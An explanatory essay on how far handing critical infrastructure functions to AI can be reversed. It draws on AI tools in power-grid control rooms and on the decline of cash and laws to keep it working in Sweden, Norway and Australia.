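# How reversible is society's delegation of critical infrastructure to AI systems?

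## What it means to hand a function over and take it back

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly harms a whole society, such as payments, electricity, water, telecommunications, health care and defence. For most of these systems' history, people ran them with switches, paper and cash, and later with conventional software. Operators have recently begun to give parts of the work to AI systems, usually one task at a time and usually assuming they can take a task back if things go badly. Older handoffs, above all the replacement of cash by digital payment, offer evidence on how far that assumption holds.

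On 17 September 2026, New York State's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to file an inventory of every use they make of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists some uses that regulators already knew about: predicting outages, finding spare room on the network for large new customers, and reading drone images of trees near power lines. The commission's worries included hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts), cyberattack and "functional brittleness". According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), the companies must report twice a year, and the requirement is among the first of its kind in the United States. The order suggests that the commission had no full list of its own.

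Suppose that in 2028 one of these utilities loses faith in its outage-prediction model. It might well be able to buy a different model, or get through one bad storm without any model, but be unable to return permanently to the way its engineers predicted outages before.

### Three forms of reversal

A handoff is the transfer of a function from one way of doing it (people, paper, cash) to another (a digital or AI system). A fallback is another way of performing the function that people can use when the main system stops. It has to work in the same circumstances that stopped the main system. A phone app is a poor fallback for a card terminal if both need the same mobile network. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI failures could spread, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that protective arrangements that look separate may fail together when they rely on the same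 communications or institutions. A planner therefore learns rather little from counting these arrangements.

If a card-only café's payment company raises its fees, the owner orders a terminal from a competitor and has it working within the week. This is a *change of supplier*, the weakest form of reversal, in which the function stays automated and only the provider changes. If the card network fails one Saturday, she accepts banknotes, makes change from her own purse and sells somewhat less than usual. This is a *temporary fallback*, in which the older method carries the function for hours or weeks, often at reduced capacity.

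Now suppose she wants to take cash every day, as she did ten years ago. That would be *full restoration*, where the older way again carries the function in normal times. She needs coins and small notes in the morning and somewhere to deposit her takings at night. If the café is in Sweden, cash machines give out neither coins nor the smaller notes. Deposit machines don't accept coins either, and they take only around 500 to 1,000 kronor a day, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026), the annual review by Sweden's central bank. She can reverse the handoff within a week in one sense and within minutes in another, but she may be unable to achieve full restoration unless banks and security firms also change what they do.

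The claim that one can always switch an AI system off has the same ambiguity. Switching it off is usually possible, but what happens next depends on which of these reversals is available, and success at an easy one is no evidence that a harder one would work.

### Four measures

Cases as different as a power cut and a banknote shortage need a common yardstick. Four quantities do most of the work:

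- **Time to reverse**: how long it takes, from the decision to go back, until the other way is carrying the load.
- **Cost**: the bill for rebuilding what has gone, plus the standing bill for a fallback that sits idle most of the year.
- **Share of normal capacity recovered**: a hospital that goes over to paper and treats half its usual patients has recovered half.
- **Who bears the loss meanwhile**: this need not be the organisation that chose the handoff.

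A Swedish case from 2025 illustrates the measures, although it did not involve AI. Bankomat, a cash-machine operator owned jointly by the banks, had relied on the security firm Loomis to fill and empty its machines. For several years Loomis was the only company in Sweden that carried cash. In mid-2025 Bankomat took over the job itself. This resembled a change of supplier, the weakest form of reversal, because the machines and notes stayed the same while different people drove the vans. Even so, the Riksbank found that up to 30 per cent of Bankomat's cash and deposit machines were out of service at certain times between May and September. The disruption lasted about five months and fell on the public, most heavily in counties where only one or a few machines still worked.

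Calling the loss of a function irreversible requires evidence of the mechanism that prevents its restoration. If nobody has managed to restore it after ten years, that alone is not enough evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about catastrophes, but it applies just as well to cash.

### The right to take back and the ability to do so

An organisation may keep full legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, yet find the system increasingly hard to stop because the organisation has no workable alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki's account of dependence therefore centres on whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", whatever nominal right people retain to withdraw it. They apply a similar test to human approval of individual decisions, which is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to weigh it, authority to intervene and some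 means of changing the outcome.

Their argument is conceptual, but Swedish cash offers a measured example of the same gap. Swedish law requires that at least 99.7 per cent of the population live within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. The banks continued to meet that target during the Bankomat disruption, largely because the official count includes ICA supermarkets. In December 2025 these made up just under 41 per cent of the withdrawal points that banks count towards their duty. But ICA tills pay out cash only to customers of ICA Banken and Swedbank, and only when the shop thinks it has enough in the drawer, so most other people could not use a large part of the official network. The telecoms regulator, which supervises the rule, has also calculated that 838 machines in Sweden's three largest cities could close without breaching it. The Riksbank notes this with some concern, because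 the cash chain would then have far less capacity in a major disruption.

For an AI system, the formal right to take a function back is typically a contract clause or a line in a policy that lets the operator terminate. The practical ability requires people who can still do the work, data in a form others can use, and an exit plan, which sets out in writing, and has been tested, how to leave a supplier or system without interrupting the function. Any of these can decay while the contract stays the same. People lose skills they stop using, which researchers call deskilling. The thesis of gradual disempowerment, that many small, sensible handoffs to AI add up to a lasting loss of human influence, depends heavily on this kind of decay.

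### The cash chain

As a means of payment, cash is more like a service than an object. Several firms perform the service in sequence, and economists and central banks call this sequence the cash chain. In Sweden, the Riksbank describes the chain in detail, and it runs as follows.

The central bank issues notes and coins. Security firms, today Loomis and Bankomat, transport them around the country and store, sort and count them. Banks let customers withdraw cash, mostly from Bankomat's machines and at shop tills. Customers can then spend it only if there is cash acceptance, meaning that sellers are willing or legally required to take banknotes and coins. Sellers need somewhere to deposit the day's takings, and the security firms carry the cash back, eventually to the central bank, which redeems it.

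The central bank therefore handles both ends of the cash chain, and mainly private companies do the work in between. Printing more notes does not enable more cafés to accept them, but the central bank can make the companies' work cheaper and watch for gaps in it. During 2025 and early 2026 the Riksbank opened two new cash offices, in Malmö and Sundsvall, and let the two carriers keep central-bank notes on their own premises, which saves them transport. Companies whose work affects access to cash must also notify the Riksbank if they plan to stop.

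Each link depends on the others. A shop that cannot deposit its takings has a good reason to refuse cash. Customers who cannot spend notes stop withdrawing them, so the machines are used less and the carrier has fewer stops over which to spread the cost of a van and its crew. Cash can disappear this way without anyone deciding that it should. Bringing it back is harder, because a bank that reinstalls a machine gains little if the shops nearby have stopped taking notes, and the shops gain little by taking notes again if they have nowhere to deposit them. Somebody has to restore several links at about the same time. The technical term is hysteresis, which means that restoring something takes more than it took to lose it.

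All this makes cash a useful test case for delegation to AI. Shops, banks and customers gradually displaced cash through many separate choices, each reasonable for whoever made it, and some states, including Sweden and Norway, later wanted to reverse part of the change.

Unlike a skill, cash doesn't deteriorate with disuse and takes no training to use, so the comparison probably understates how hard it is to take a function back when the fallback is a human skill. It overstates the difficulty where an AI system sits on top of an older procedure that people still carry out every day. Which case applies depends on how much of the work the AI has taken over.

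### AI in the power grid in late 2026

Electricity is the natural example, since communications depend on it, and finance, logistics and emergency services depend on communications. An AI system in a control room can advise the people there, act once they approve, or act alone.

In most documented uses, AI gives advice. The US Energy Department uses it to search for weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). In Britain, the national system operator, NESO, is still designing its tools. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes work with Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, on software to optimise the instructions the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The NESO roadmap includes a period of shadowing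 for two of the tools. During shadowing, software normally runs alongside staff without taking over their work, so there is nothing yet to reverse.

California's grid operator, California ISO, has gone further. In July 2025 it began piloting a generative AI platform to review outage requests, in which the owners of power plants and lines ask to take equipment out of service. In *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform* (2025), Smart Energy International described the pilot as a first for a US grid operator. More than 500 requests for generators and 200 for transmission lines arrive every day, and reviewing them takes analysts around 40 hours in total, or a little over three minutes each. The system was in daily use by the time of a 2026 engineering conference. Its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps) now go through more than 500 next-day requests in under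 eight minutes each night, before the human reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, a senior vice-president of OATI, which sells the platform.

On that account, California could drop the AI tomorrow and return to 40 hours of reading, as long as it still employs people with the time and knowledge to do it. Khuhro says that grid operators now often have less institutional experience to draw on than their predecessors had, and offers this as a reason to adopt AI. It is equally a sign that the fallback may be weakening for reasons unrelated to AI. Changing supplier already looks awkward, because OATI also provides the outage-management software in which the agents work. The agents run entirely inside OATI's data centres, where Latitude Media reports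 that the grid operator's data was already held. For now, California may find it easier to go back to people than to switch to another vendor, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

In the Chinese city of Jiaxing, the line between advice and action is less clear. On the morning of 30 July 2025, hours after a typhoon came ashore, the local grid company's "virtual chief dispatcher", Qihang, helped a human dispatcher deal with a tripped circuit. China Daily (2025) calls Qihang an auxiliary decision-making system, so people still make the main decisions. But it also makes phone calls, generates tickets at one click and sends out work orders automatically. A dispatcher at the company said that in a pilot in nearby Pinghu, Qihang cut the time spent retrieving information by 30 per cent and raised efficiency in critical operations by more than 40 per cent. Without it, dispatchers would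 have to make up for those gains themselves.

The clearest report of an AI system operating equipment comes from Xinchang, a county in the same province. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local network. An AI dispatch agent, which engineers had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of five power lines. This ended the reverse flow. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) does not mention a dispatcher approving the commands. Its use of "instantly" and "automatically" suggests that the agent acted alone but does not prove it.

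This is a pilot in one county, and human dispatchers could presumably still take over. That may become harder later. The county's use of local renewable power has risen by about 32 per cent in a year, and the company plans to extend the system across the province. If the province then builds more solar panels because the agent can balance their output, dispatchers who take back control will have a grid that is harder to balance than the one they handed over.

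Physical work is moving in the same direction. Li reports in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* that the State Grid Corporation of China plans to spend 6.8 billion yuan (around a billion US dollars) in 2026 on about 8,500 robots for inspection, emergency response, logistics and work on live lines. The plan does not show how much the robots will do without supervision, but a company that lets its line crews go cannot rehire them in a week if it needs them as a fallback.

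*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, were limiting wider use of AI among utilities. One expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to trace afterwards which data an AI system had used, which steps it had taken and why. That makes the system's work hard to check, and it is a bigger problem for a crew that has to take over mid-shift without knowing which adjustments the system has already made.

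## Sweden and Norway: cash fell out of use and the law now requires shops to take it

The AI systems now used in power grids are too new for anyone to have learned much about reversing their adoption. Cash has been losing ground to other forms of payment for longer, and its use has fallen about as far in Sweden and Norway as anywhere in the world. Both countries have since passed laws to keep cash usable. Their experience gives some idea of how much of an older system a society can recover after most people have changed their habits.

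### How Swedes stopped paying in cash

The Riksbank asks a random sample of the Swedish public how they paid for their last purchase in a physical shop. About 40 per cent said cash in 2010, 10 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in 2025. Around 92 per cent now say they paid by card, either plastic or on a phone.

The question counts purchases regardless of size, so a cup of coffee counts as much as a sofa. The 2023 figure was a small rise from 8 per cent the year before. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024* (2024) gives one possible explanation, which is that people were spending notes they had withdrawn when Russia invaded Ukraine, since other data still showed a decline. The 2025 survey ran from 8 to 19 September, near the end of Bankomat's months of disruption, so some of the fall to 5 per cent may reflect empty machines more than changed habits. Cash use is still clearly declining, as the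 share of people who said they sometimes took money out of a cash machine fell from 71 per cent in 2023 to 56 per cent in 2025.

Swedes are less happy about the decline of cash than their behaviour suggests. Seven in ten households say they could manage without it, yet almost half of respondents think its decline is a bad thing, up from 36 per cent in 2022. A person can find cards easier on every shopping trip and still want cash to work when cards fail. But shops respond to how customers pay, and they can't tell from a card payment that the customer wants cash as a backup.

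Judging by the links in the cash chain, when fewer people use cash, fewer shops accept it and cash services shrink, which leads still more people to stop using it. Economists call this kind of market two-sided, meaning that the service is worth more to each side when there are more people on the other. Telephones are the standard example. Such networks tend to grow slowly at first and then quickly, and they can shrink in the same way.

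The evidence for the loop is uneven. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024* found that 37 per cent of people in 2022, and half in 2023, said a shop had refused their cash. The bank could not tell whether more shops were refusing cash or more people were trying to get rid of old notes. In 2025 the figure was about one in three of those who had wanted to pay in cash, so refusals have not risen steadily. Small firms that stopped taking cash give security as the main reason, followed by the time cash takes to handle and the difficulty of depositing the day's takings. The third reason is the part of the loop that runs through cash services, and it seems real but secondary.

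One shopkeeper reported seldom banking cash because the bank was far away and the fees were too high. The shopkeeper instead took the small sums in the till as private wages and spent them at other shops, which then had to accept the notes.

### A date for the end of cash

That comment comes from a survey in *När slutar svenska handlare acceptera kontanter?* ("When will Swedish merchants stop accepting cash?") by Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2018), who worked at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Copenhagen Business School and the Riksbank. They wanted to know when an ordinary shop would no longer find it worthwhile to accept cash. In April 2017 a research firm sent their questionnaire to 6,787 shops belonging to two trade associations and received 741 complete responses, a response rate of 10.9 per cent.

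At that point 97 per cent of the shops took cash, which made up 18 per cent of their sales. About 84 per cent said they could decide for themselves whether to keep taking it. The future of cash therefore depended largely on thousands of separate decisions, and the researchers modelled one of them.

In their model a shop takes cash as long as the profit on cash sales covers the cost of handling it. Call the shop's margin *x* (the part of the price left after paying for the goods), the handling cost per krona of cash *v*, and the fixed yearly cost of having cash at all *c*. The yearly cash sales at which the shop breaks even are then

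*r\** = *c* / (*x* − *v*)

They estimated that an average member of the trade federation, with a turnover of SEK 8.5 million and a margin of 32 per cent, had a fixed cost of just under SEK 175,000 and a handling cost of 0.27 öre per krona (an öre is a hundredth of a krona). The break-even point is therefore roughly SEK 550,000, or 6.5 per cent of turnover, which they give as about 7 per cent.

The forecast also assumes that the cash share would keep falling by 15 per cent a year, as it had in the Riksbank's survey between 2010 and 2016. A shop that began 2017 with 18 per cent of its sales in cash would then reach the break-even share of 6.5 per cent after a little over six years, on 24 March 2023. The estimate is too rough to justify an exact day, since a break-even share of 7 per cent would move the date to October 2022.

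Newspapers embraced the prediction anyway. Leary wrote in *Sweden could stop using cash by 2023* that the country was on track to give up cash completely. The calculation gave only the date when accepting cash would stop being profitable for an average shop, although the researchers also concluded that Sweden would be cash-free "in practice" from that day. They thought the date was, if anything, too late, because shops would copy one another. Many shops also expected to stop accepting cash, 26 per cent by 2020 and another 24 per cent by 2025.

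Cash use fell roughly as forecast, but acceptance hardly changed. In June 2023, three months after the date, 88 per cent of retailers still took cash, according to Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2023), a survey of 300 shops by the Swedish trade federation. In April 2026 the figure was 85 per cent, according to the new edition, Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026). Grocers were at 95 per cent, the same as in 2020, while sellers of durable goods such as furniture and electronics had fallen from 88 to 75 per cent. Of all the shops, 78 per cent now expected never to stop taking cash.

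The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) gives lower figures, with 71 per cent of firms in retail, restaurants and hairdressing taking cash, and only 45 per cent of those selling building materials. A year later the share among small businesses was 67 per cent. The trade federation surveys its own members, while the Riksbank surveys a random sample of companies, so the lower figures are probably more accurate for Swedish shops in general. In both surveys, far more than half of shops still take cash, although very few customers use it.

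*Old Soldiers Never Die* (Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf, 2025) still concludes, from the same 741 answers and public data, that Sweden became a cash-free society on 24 March 2023. It defines such a society as one where cash "is no longer a generally accepted medium of exchange". The conclusion is hard to reconcile with that year's surveys of shops, unless "generally accepted" means something stricter than acceptance by most shops. The researchers have a better case on how much cash is used. TechCentral reports an estimate by Hedman that cash fell from 18 to 8 per cent of business payments in the five years to the end of 2022. A 15 per cent yearly decline would produce exactly that fall, so the estimate may come partly from the model and be a weak check on it.

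Over half of the shops expected to lose only 6 to 10 per cent of sales if they refused notes, which for an average shop is between a third and just over half of its cash trade. The model's simplest assumption is that every cash customer would leave. Using the shops' own estimates instead raises the break-even point to between 12 and 20 per cent. On those numbers, many shops were already losing money on cash in 2017, which makes it harder to explain why 97 per cent of shops still took it.

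One likely reason is that shops didn't notice how much cash cost them. Handling cash took the average shop 113 minutes of work a day and cost about 4.1 per cent of the cash it took in, against roughly 0.4 per cent for debit cards. Yet only 40 per cent of shops considered cash expensive, while 54 per cent said so of debit cards. Card fees appear on an invoice, whereas staff count the till at the end of a shift the owner is paying for anyway. The other reason is that shops feared annoying customers. Of ten factors that would decide whether they stopped taking cash, they scored a bad reaction from customers highest, at 4.1 out of 5, and distance to the nearest bank lowest.

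Arvidsson and colleagues acknowledged that problems with electronic systems, or a reaction against depending too heavily on one way of paying, might slow the decline of cash. In the 2025 report, many shops that took cash mentioned crisis and war as a reason, though customer demand mattered most.

A cost calculation predicted customers' habits fairly well but was badly wrong about shops, so such calculations are only a partial guide to when a fallback will disappear. Shops that should have dropped cash on cost grounds kept it for years out of inertia, courtesy and perhaps poor bookkeeping. Society benefits when businesses keep a fallback longer than makes financial sense, but no one has committed to doing so.

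### Why it takes more to bring a shop back than to keep it

An invented example shows where the hysteresis in cash comes from. A shop makes 10,000 sales a month, with a margin of SEK 30 on each. Handling cash costs it SEK 6,000 a month in staff time, fees and collection. If it refused cash, four-fifths of its cash customers would reluctantly pay by card, and the other fifth would shop elsewhere.

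Suppose that 10 per cent of the shop's sales, or 1,000 a month, are in cash. If it refused cash, it would lose 200 of those sales and SEK 6,000 in margin, which equals the monthly cost of accepting cash. Below this break-even point of 10 per cent, a shopkeeper who cares only about profit would stop accepting cash.

Now suppose the shop has stopped taking cash, and customers begin to want to use it again. The shop has sold its safe and ended its contract with the carrier, and half the staff have never balanced a till. Starting again adds SEK 2,500 a month in costs, spread over the life of a new contract. Cash must now bring in SEK 8,500 a month to be worthwhile, which requires a cash share of just over 14 per cent.

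| Share of customers who want to pay cash | Monthly margin at stake (SEK) | Shop that takes cash already | Shop that has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 10,800 | keeps it | takes it again |
| 12% | 7,200 | keeps it | stays cash-free |
| 8% | 4,800 | drops it | stays cash-free |

The middle row matters most. In it, two shops with the same customers, prices and costs are both right to behave differently, because one stopped taking cash at some point and the other didn't. To work out which one takes cash, one would need to know their history as well as today's figures.

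At Sweden's present 5 per cent, accepting cash protects SEK 3,000 of this shop's monthly margin and costs it SEK 6,000, so a subsidy of SEK 3,000 a month would be enough to keep it taking cash. Bringing back a shop that had already stopped would take SEK 5,500 a month. In this made-up case, a government that acts before shops stop taking cash can therefore support almost twice as many for the same money, and the gap widens as restarting becomes more expensive.

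The arithmetic leaves out two things. First, the share of customers who pay cash can change. When one shop stops taking cash, its cash customers may at first go to neighbouring shops, which gives those shops a reason to keep accepting it, and only later stop carrying notes altogether. Second, real shops change their policies more slowly than the shop in this calculation, as the last few years have shown. The same inertia that kept Swedish shops taking cash below their break-even point would presumably keep cash-free shops from taking it again above theirs.

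The Riksbank found in 2025 that around half of the small businesses that refuse cash stopped taking it in the previous five years, but a third have never taken it. The businesses that never took cash have no old routine to restart.

### What Sweden has done to keep cash working

Swedish efforts to rebuild have gone into supply, access and acceptance, with rather different results.

The Riksbank's new offices in Malmö and Sundsvall and its storage arrangement with the carriers should put stocks of notes in more places and make the upper part of the supply chain cheaper. Shops in small towns will save money only if the carriers and banks pass the saving on to them.

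The number of cash carriers also matters. Loomis became the only one in 2020 when it bought its competitor. Bankomat set up its own transport in mid-2025, giving Sweden a second carrier, which should make the system safer in the long run. In the short run, the change caused that summer's disruption, which was a useful test of the rules on access.

The banks met their legal target for withdrawals throughout, but missed the one for business deposits. The rules allow no more than 1.22 per cent of the population to live over 25 kilometres from a place where businesses can deposit their takings. In July 2025 the telecoms regulator, which supervises this, found too few such places and passed the case to Finansinspektionen, the financial supervisor. According to the Riksbank, Finansinspektionen dropped the case without penalising anyone, because there was no national shortage when the case arrived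 or on the day after the incident.

The access rule still helps keep cash machines open where distances are long. Its limits are national, and four-fifths of the people whom the withdrawal rule leaves out (the 0.3 per cent who may live further away) are in four northern counties. The county board in Dalarna considers this unfair to the north. But those counties have lost fewer withdrawal and deposit points than the rest of the country, and in places have gained some. Closing one machine there can push the banks over the limit, so they keep it. Closing one in a large city makes no difference to the count, which is why the regulator could find 838 city machines to spare. The rule measures how far people are from a machine, which is what matters to a pensioner in a village in normal times, but not how many people the machines could serve.

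The Riksbank wants stricter conditions for what counts as a withdrawal point, and wants banks to have a contract with any other provider whose machines or tills they count. The contract requirement would deal with the supermarket tills that customers of most banks can't use. It seems the most useful of the pending changes because it would bring the official number closer to what people would find in an emergency.

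Since 1 July 2026, the new law has required grocery shops and pharmacies with a staffed till to take notes and coins, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026), a report from the news agency TT. They need not take more than 25 coins. A shop is exempt if it has only self-scanning, if cash would put its staff at clear risk, or if the cost would endanger the business. The law doesn't cover public authorities. It is meant to help people who can't pay digitally and to keep payments going in a crisis or a cyberattack. It has no system of supervision and no sanctions.

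The grocers have some reasonable objections to the law. Ulrika Dahlin, who handles preparedness at the grocery trade association Svensk Dagligvaruhandel, complained to TT that it doesn't say exactly what entitles a shop to the safety exemption. She also regretted that it leaves out health centres, and warned that the cost of maintaining the country's cash system might now fall on a handful of businesses. The invented shop above illustrates this last concern, since it loses SEK 3,000 a month by accepting cash when 5 per cent of its sales are in cash. If cash serves as a national backup, grocers and pharmacies are paying for it on behalf of other retailers, such as furniture shops.

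Coop, a chain of about 800 shops, was more relaxed. Its press chief said that in some situations cash might be the only way of paying that worked. One Coop shop will still stay cash-free after repeated robberies. *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen*, from the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, cites TT as reporting that some shops have announced they will not comply, and concludes that this is no real comeback for cash. That conclusion is fair, but the shop in TT's story is using a legal exemption rather than refusing to comply.

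The law mainly stops grocers from giving up cash and restores very little of the acceptance already lost. Before it took effect, 95 per cent of grocers in the trade federation's survey took cash, as did 85 per cent of shops selling essential goods in the Riksbank's random sample from 2024. The duty could therefore change practice at somewhere between one in twenty and one in seven of the shops it covers, and some of those will be exempt. The trades in which acceptance has been falling can still refuse cash. Given the arithmetic above, keeping grocers from giving up cash is sensible and probably inexpensive.

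In December 2025 the government also proposed that the large banks should have to provide businesses with change and a suitable way to deposit their takings, and that private individuals should have somewhere to deposit cash within a reasonable distance. These measures matter at least as much as the duty on shops, because a grocer who has to accept cash also needs an easy way to deposit it. The Riksbank supported all the proposals and wanted to extend the duty to accept cash to staffed petrol stations, because fuel is important in a crisis and the large chains already take cash there.

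Small businesses already treat cash as a backup. In the Riksbank's 2025 survey, 86 per cent said they could take payments without their usual internet connection, most commonly by cash or by Swish, the Swedish banks' mobile payment app, which still needs a network connection of some kind.

### Norway's stronger law and unchanged habits

Norway acted earlier than Sweden and went further. Norges Bank's *The right to pay cash* (2024) sets out the rule, which took effect on 1 October 2024. A business that regularly sells to consumers on its premises must let them pay in cash if they can pay there in some other way. It must normally give change if it has any. The exceptions are vending machines, unstaffed premises, places open only to a limited group, and sums above NOK 20,000. The rule covers furniture shops and hairdressers as well as grocers, and it does not exempt shops that fear robbery or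 find cash too expensive.

Since 1 May 2025, Norwegian businesses that refuse cash have risked a fine. Consumers can complain to the Consumer Authority, Forbrukertilsynet, which uses dialogue and guidance as well as sanctions in its supervisory work, according to its *Årsrapport 2025*. The power to fine doesn't guarantee that fines will be imposed, but it gives reluctant Norwegian shopkeepers a reason to comply that Swedish ones don't have.

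None of this has changed how Norwegians pay. Norges Bank's *Financial Infrastructure Report 2026* reports that cash made up 3 per cent of payments in shops in 2026, compared with 2 per cent in 2024 and 2025 and between 3 and 4 per cent from 2020 to 2023. Differences of one point are to be expected in a survey.

Earlier in that series, cash fell from 11 per cent in 2017 to 9 per cent in 2019, then to 3 per cent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The pandemic gave people a temporary reason to avoid notes, but cash use didn't recover after that reason went away. This looks a good deal like hysteresis, this time among customers, although the slow decline before 2020 might have brought cash close to today's level by now anyway.

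Norway's network of cash machines and bank counters has also kept shrinking. Norges Bank's *Retail Payment Services 2025* reports 1,028 cash machines at the end of 2025, down from 1,129 a year earlier. The number of withdrawals from them fell by 20 per cent. Only 65 bank branches still handled cash over the counter. For the first time, Norwegians made more withdrawals in shops (11.2 million) than at machines (10.3 million). Customers can now both withdraw and deposit cash at 1,474 grocery shops.

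A year and a quarter after the right took effect, cash use was flat and the country had 9 per cent fewer machines. The law has so far done nothing visible to bring cash back into daily life, but that isn't the aim of Norwegian policy. The aim is for cash to work for people who need it, and for everybody when digital payment fails. In the terms used earlier, Norway is trying to secure a temporary fallback rather than full restoration.

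The share of purchases made in cash in normal times is a poor measure of that. Most people with a working card will keep using it whatever rights they have, but the law could still be the reason a shop has a cash drawer when card terminals fail. The share also doesn't show what would have happened without the law. If many shops had been about to stop taking cash, a steady share would be a success.

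In a survey that Norges Bank commissioned at the end of 2025, a quarter of the population used cash at least once a month, so cash use is less rare than the 3 per cent figure suggests. Some 42 per cent had put cash aside for emergencies, which payment statistics don't count until it is spent. The average reserve was a little over NOK 4,000, and half of those who had one held NOK 2,000 or less. The survey also found that 84 per cent thought it important to have cash in case electronic payment failed, and 59 per cent worried that they wouldn't be able to get any in an emergency.

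They have some reason to worry, because the cash service in grocery shops, the part of the system that is growing, has a serious flaw. It runs on BankAxept, Norway's national debit card system. When a shop loses its connection, BankAxept can switch to a backup mode that allows card payments but doesn't let the shop pay out cash. The service that is replacing cash machines therefore stops in one of the situations for which Norway wants cash. It is also open only to holders of BankAxept cards, and it doesn't meet the needs of businesses, which have to deposit larger sums and collect change.

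Everyday cash use is weak evidence of whether the fallback would work today, but it pays for much of the fallback. A cash machine that loses a fifth of its withdrawals in a year earns less for its owner, and two-thirds of Norway's machines belong to companies other than banks, most of which have no legal duty to run them. The right to pay in cash binds shops but does nothing to keep the machines running. A better test of the law would be to cut the payment terminals in one town for a day, count how many shops could take notes and give change and how many residents had any notes, and measure how soon the machines ran out of cash.

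Norges Bank describes the supply of cash services as vulnerable. Its last full survey of them dates from 2020 and 2021, and it wants a new one. By law, Norwegian banks must give their customers adequate cash services, including when demand jumps because electronic systems are down. If the banks don't arrange this among themselves, Norges Bank wants more detailed regulation. In guidance it drew up with retailers in 2026, it recommends that shops be able to take cash at both their ordinary and backup tills, with some change ready for each, and that staff rehearse.

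Norges Bank also keeps the 1,000-krone note in reserve. Banks can no longer order the note, which matters little in ordinary trade and which the police authority for economic crime wanted withdrawn. But it remains valid, and Norges Bank can put more of it into circulation if a serious crisis requires moving large sums of cash over long distances.

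## Australia: keeping the dominant cash carrier in business

Cash is still fairly common in Australia. It makes up around 15 per cent of payments, which has changed little for a few years, and half of Australians use it in a typical week, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Cash Distribution Framework Bill 2026* (2026), the central bank's submission to a Senate inquiry. But like Sweden until 2025, Australia had come to rely on one national cash carrier, which was losing money. In 2024 the big banks and retailers began paying the carrier more than their contracts required because they feared it would stop operating.

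### What it costs to move cash

A cash carrier needs secure depots, vehicles and guards, and most of these costs don't fall when it carries less cash. A crew takes as long to reach a country town with two customers as one with five. *Regulating Cash Distribution* (2025), a consultation paper from Australia's Council of Financial Regulators and the country's competition authority, the ACCC, describes how bank closures outside the cities leave fewer branches to share the cost of a route, so the remaining businesses pay more.

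Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a van, its crew and its share of a depot cost A$2,000 a day, and each stop adds A$10. With *n* stops a day, the average cost of a stop in dollars is

2,000 / *n* + 10

That comes to A$60 a stop at 40 stops, A$110 at 20 and A$210 at 10. A carrier charging A$70 a stop makes A$400 a day on the full route and loses A$800 a day once half the customers have gone. It would then have to charge A$110 a stop to break even. If five of the remaining 20 customers gave up cash, the break-even price would rise to about A$143. The shop in the Swedish example had its own threshold, but sharing a carrier also links shops' costs, because each shop that gives up cash makes deliveries more expensive for the others.

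*Regulating Cash Distribution in Australia*, the follow-up by the Council of Financial Regulators and the ACCC, put cash in circulation at a record of around A$110 billion. Some of that is savings, which bring the carrier little business because cash kept at home doesn't need to be transported.

The obvious way for carriers to lower the cost per stop is to merge. If two carriers each make 20 stops in the same towns at A$110 a stop, a single carrier could make all 40 at A$60 a stop. But if the number of stops then halves to 20, the cost returns to A$110 a stop, and there is no other large carrier left to merge with.

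### From merger to rescue

In September 2022 the two largest cash carriers, Linfox Armaguard and Prosegur Australia, asked the competition authority, the ACCC, for permission to merge. Together they had more than 90 per cent of the market. The ACCC agreed in June 2023 to avoid the harm that a disorderly exit by one of them would cause. In return, Armaguard gave a court-enforceable undertaking to maintain its service levels and geographic coverage and to limit price rises until September 2026. The ACCC thought three years would give governments time to consider a more lasting solution.

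The undertaking protected customers from a near-monopoly, but it also limited Armaguard's ability to raise prices and drop its worst routes, as a carrier with falling volumes normally would. Armaguard therefore needed quick savings from the merger, which it didn't get.

By Easter 2024, the merged company's viability was in serious doubt and people were asking whether parts of Australia might have to do without cash, according to The Nightly's *$50m injection to prop up cash mover Armaguard*. On 28 March, the ACCC issued the first of several emergency authorisations, which let competitors work on the problem together without breaking competition law. Later authorisations covered joint planning for what the ACCC called a "suspension, disruption or exit" of Armaguard's services.

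Eight customers took part in the rescue: the four major banks, the retail groups Coles, Woolworths and Wesfarmers, and Australia Post. Early in 2024 they offered A$26 million, and Armaguard turned it down. A few months later they agreed to pay A$50 million over the 12 months from July, subject to monthly performance targets. In July 2025 they extended their payments for another six months. By April 2026 the total had passed A$100 million, according to the Australian Banking Association's *Banks welcome progress to establish regulatory framework for cash distribution* (2026).

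The two offers may not have been alike in length or conditions, but Armaguard clearly had a strong bargaining position. Its customers could not move to another national carrier, and any of the eight could have stopped paying and left the bill to the other seven. Smaller banks, pubs and chemists needed the same vans but were not part of the rescue. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA opening statement to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee* (2026) stressed that the eight had paid voluntarily, on top of their contracts. The association meant this as praise for its members, but it also meant that the firm carrying cash, the whole country's fallback, depended on money that nobody had to give.

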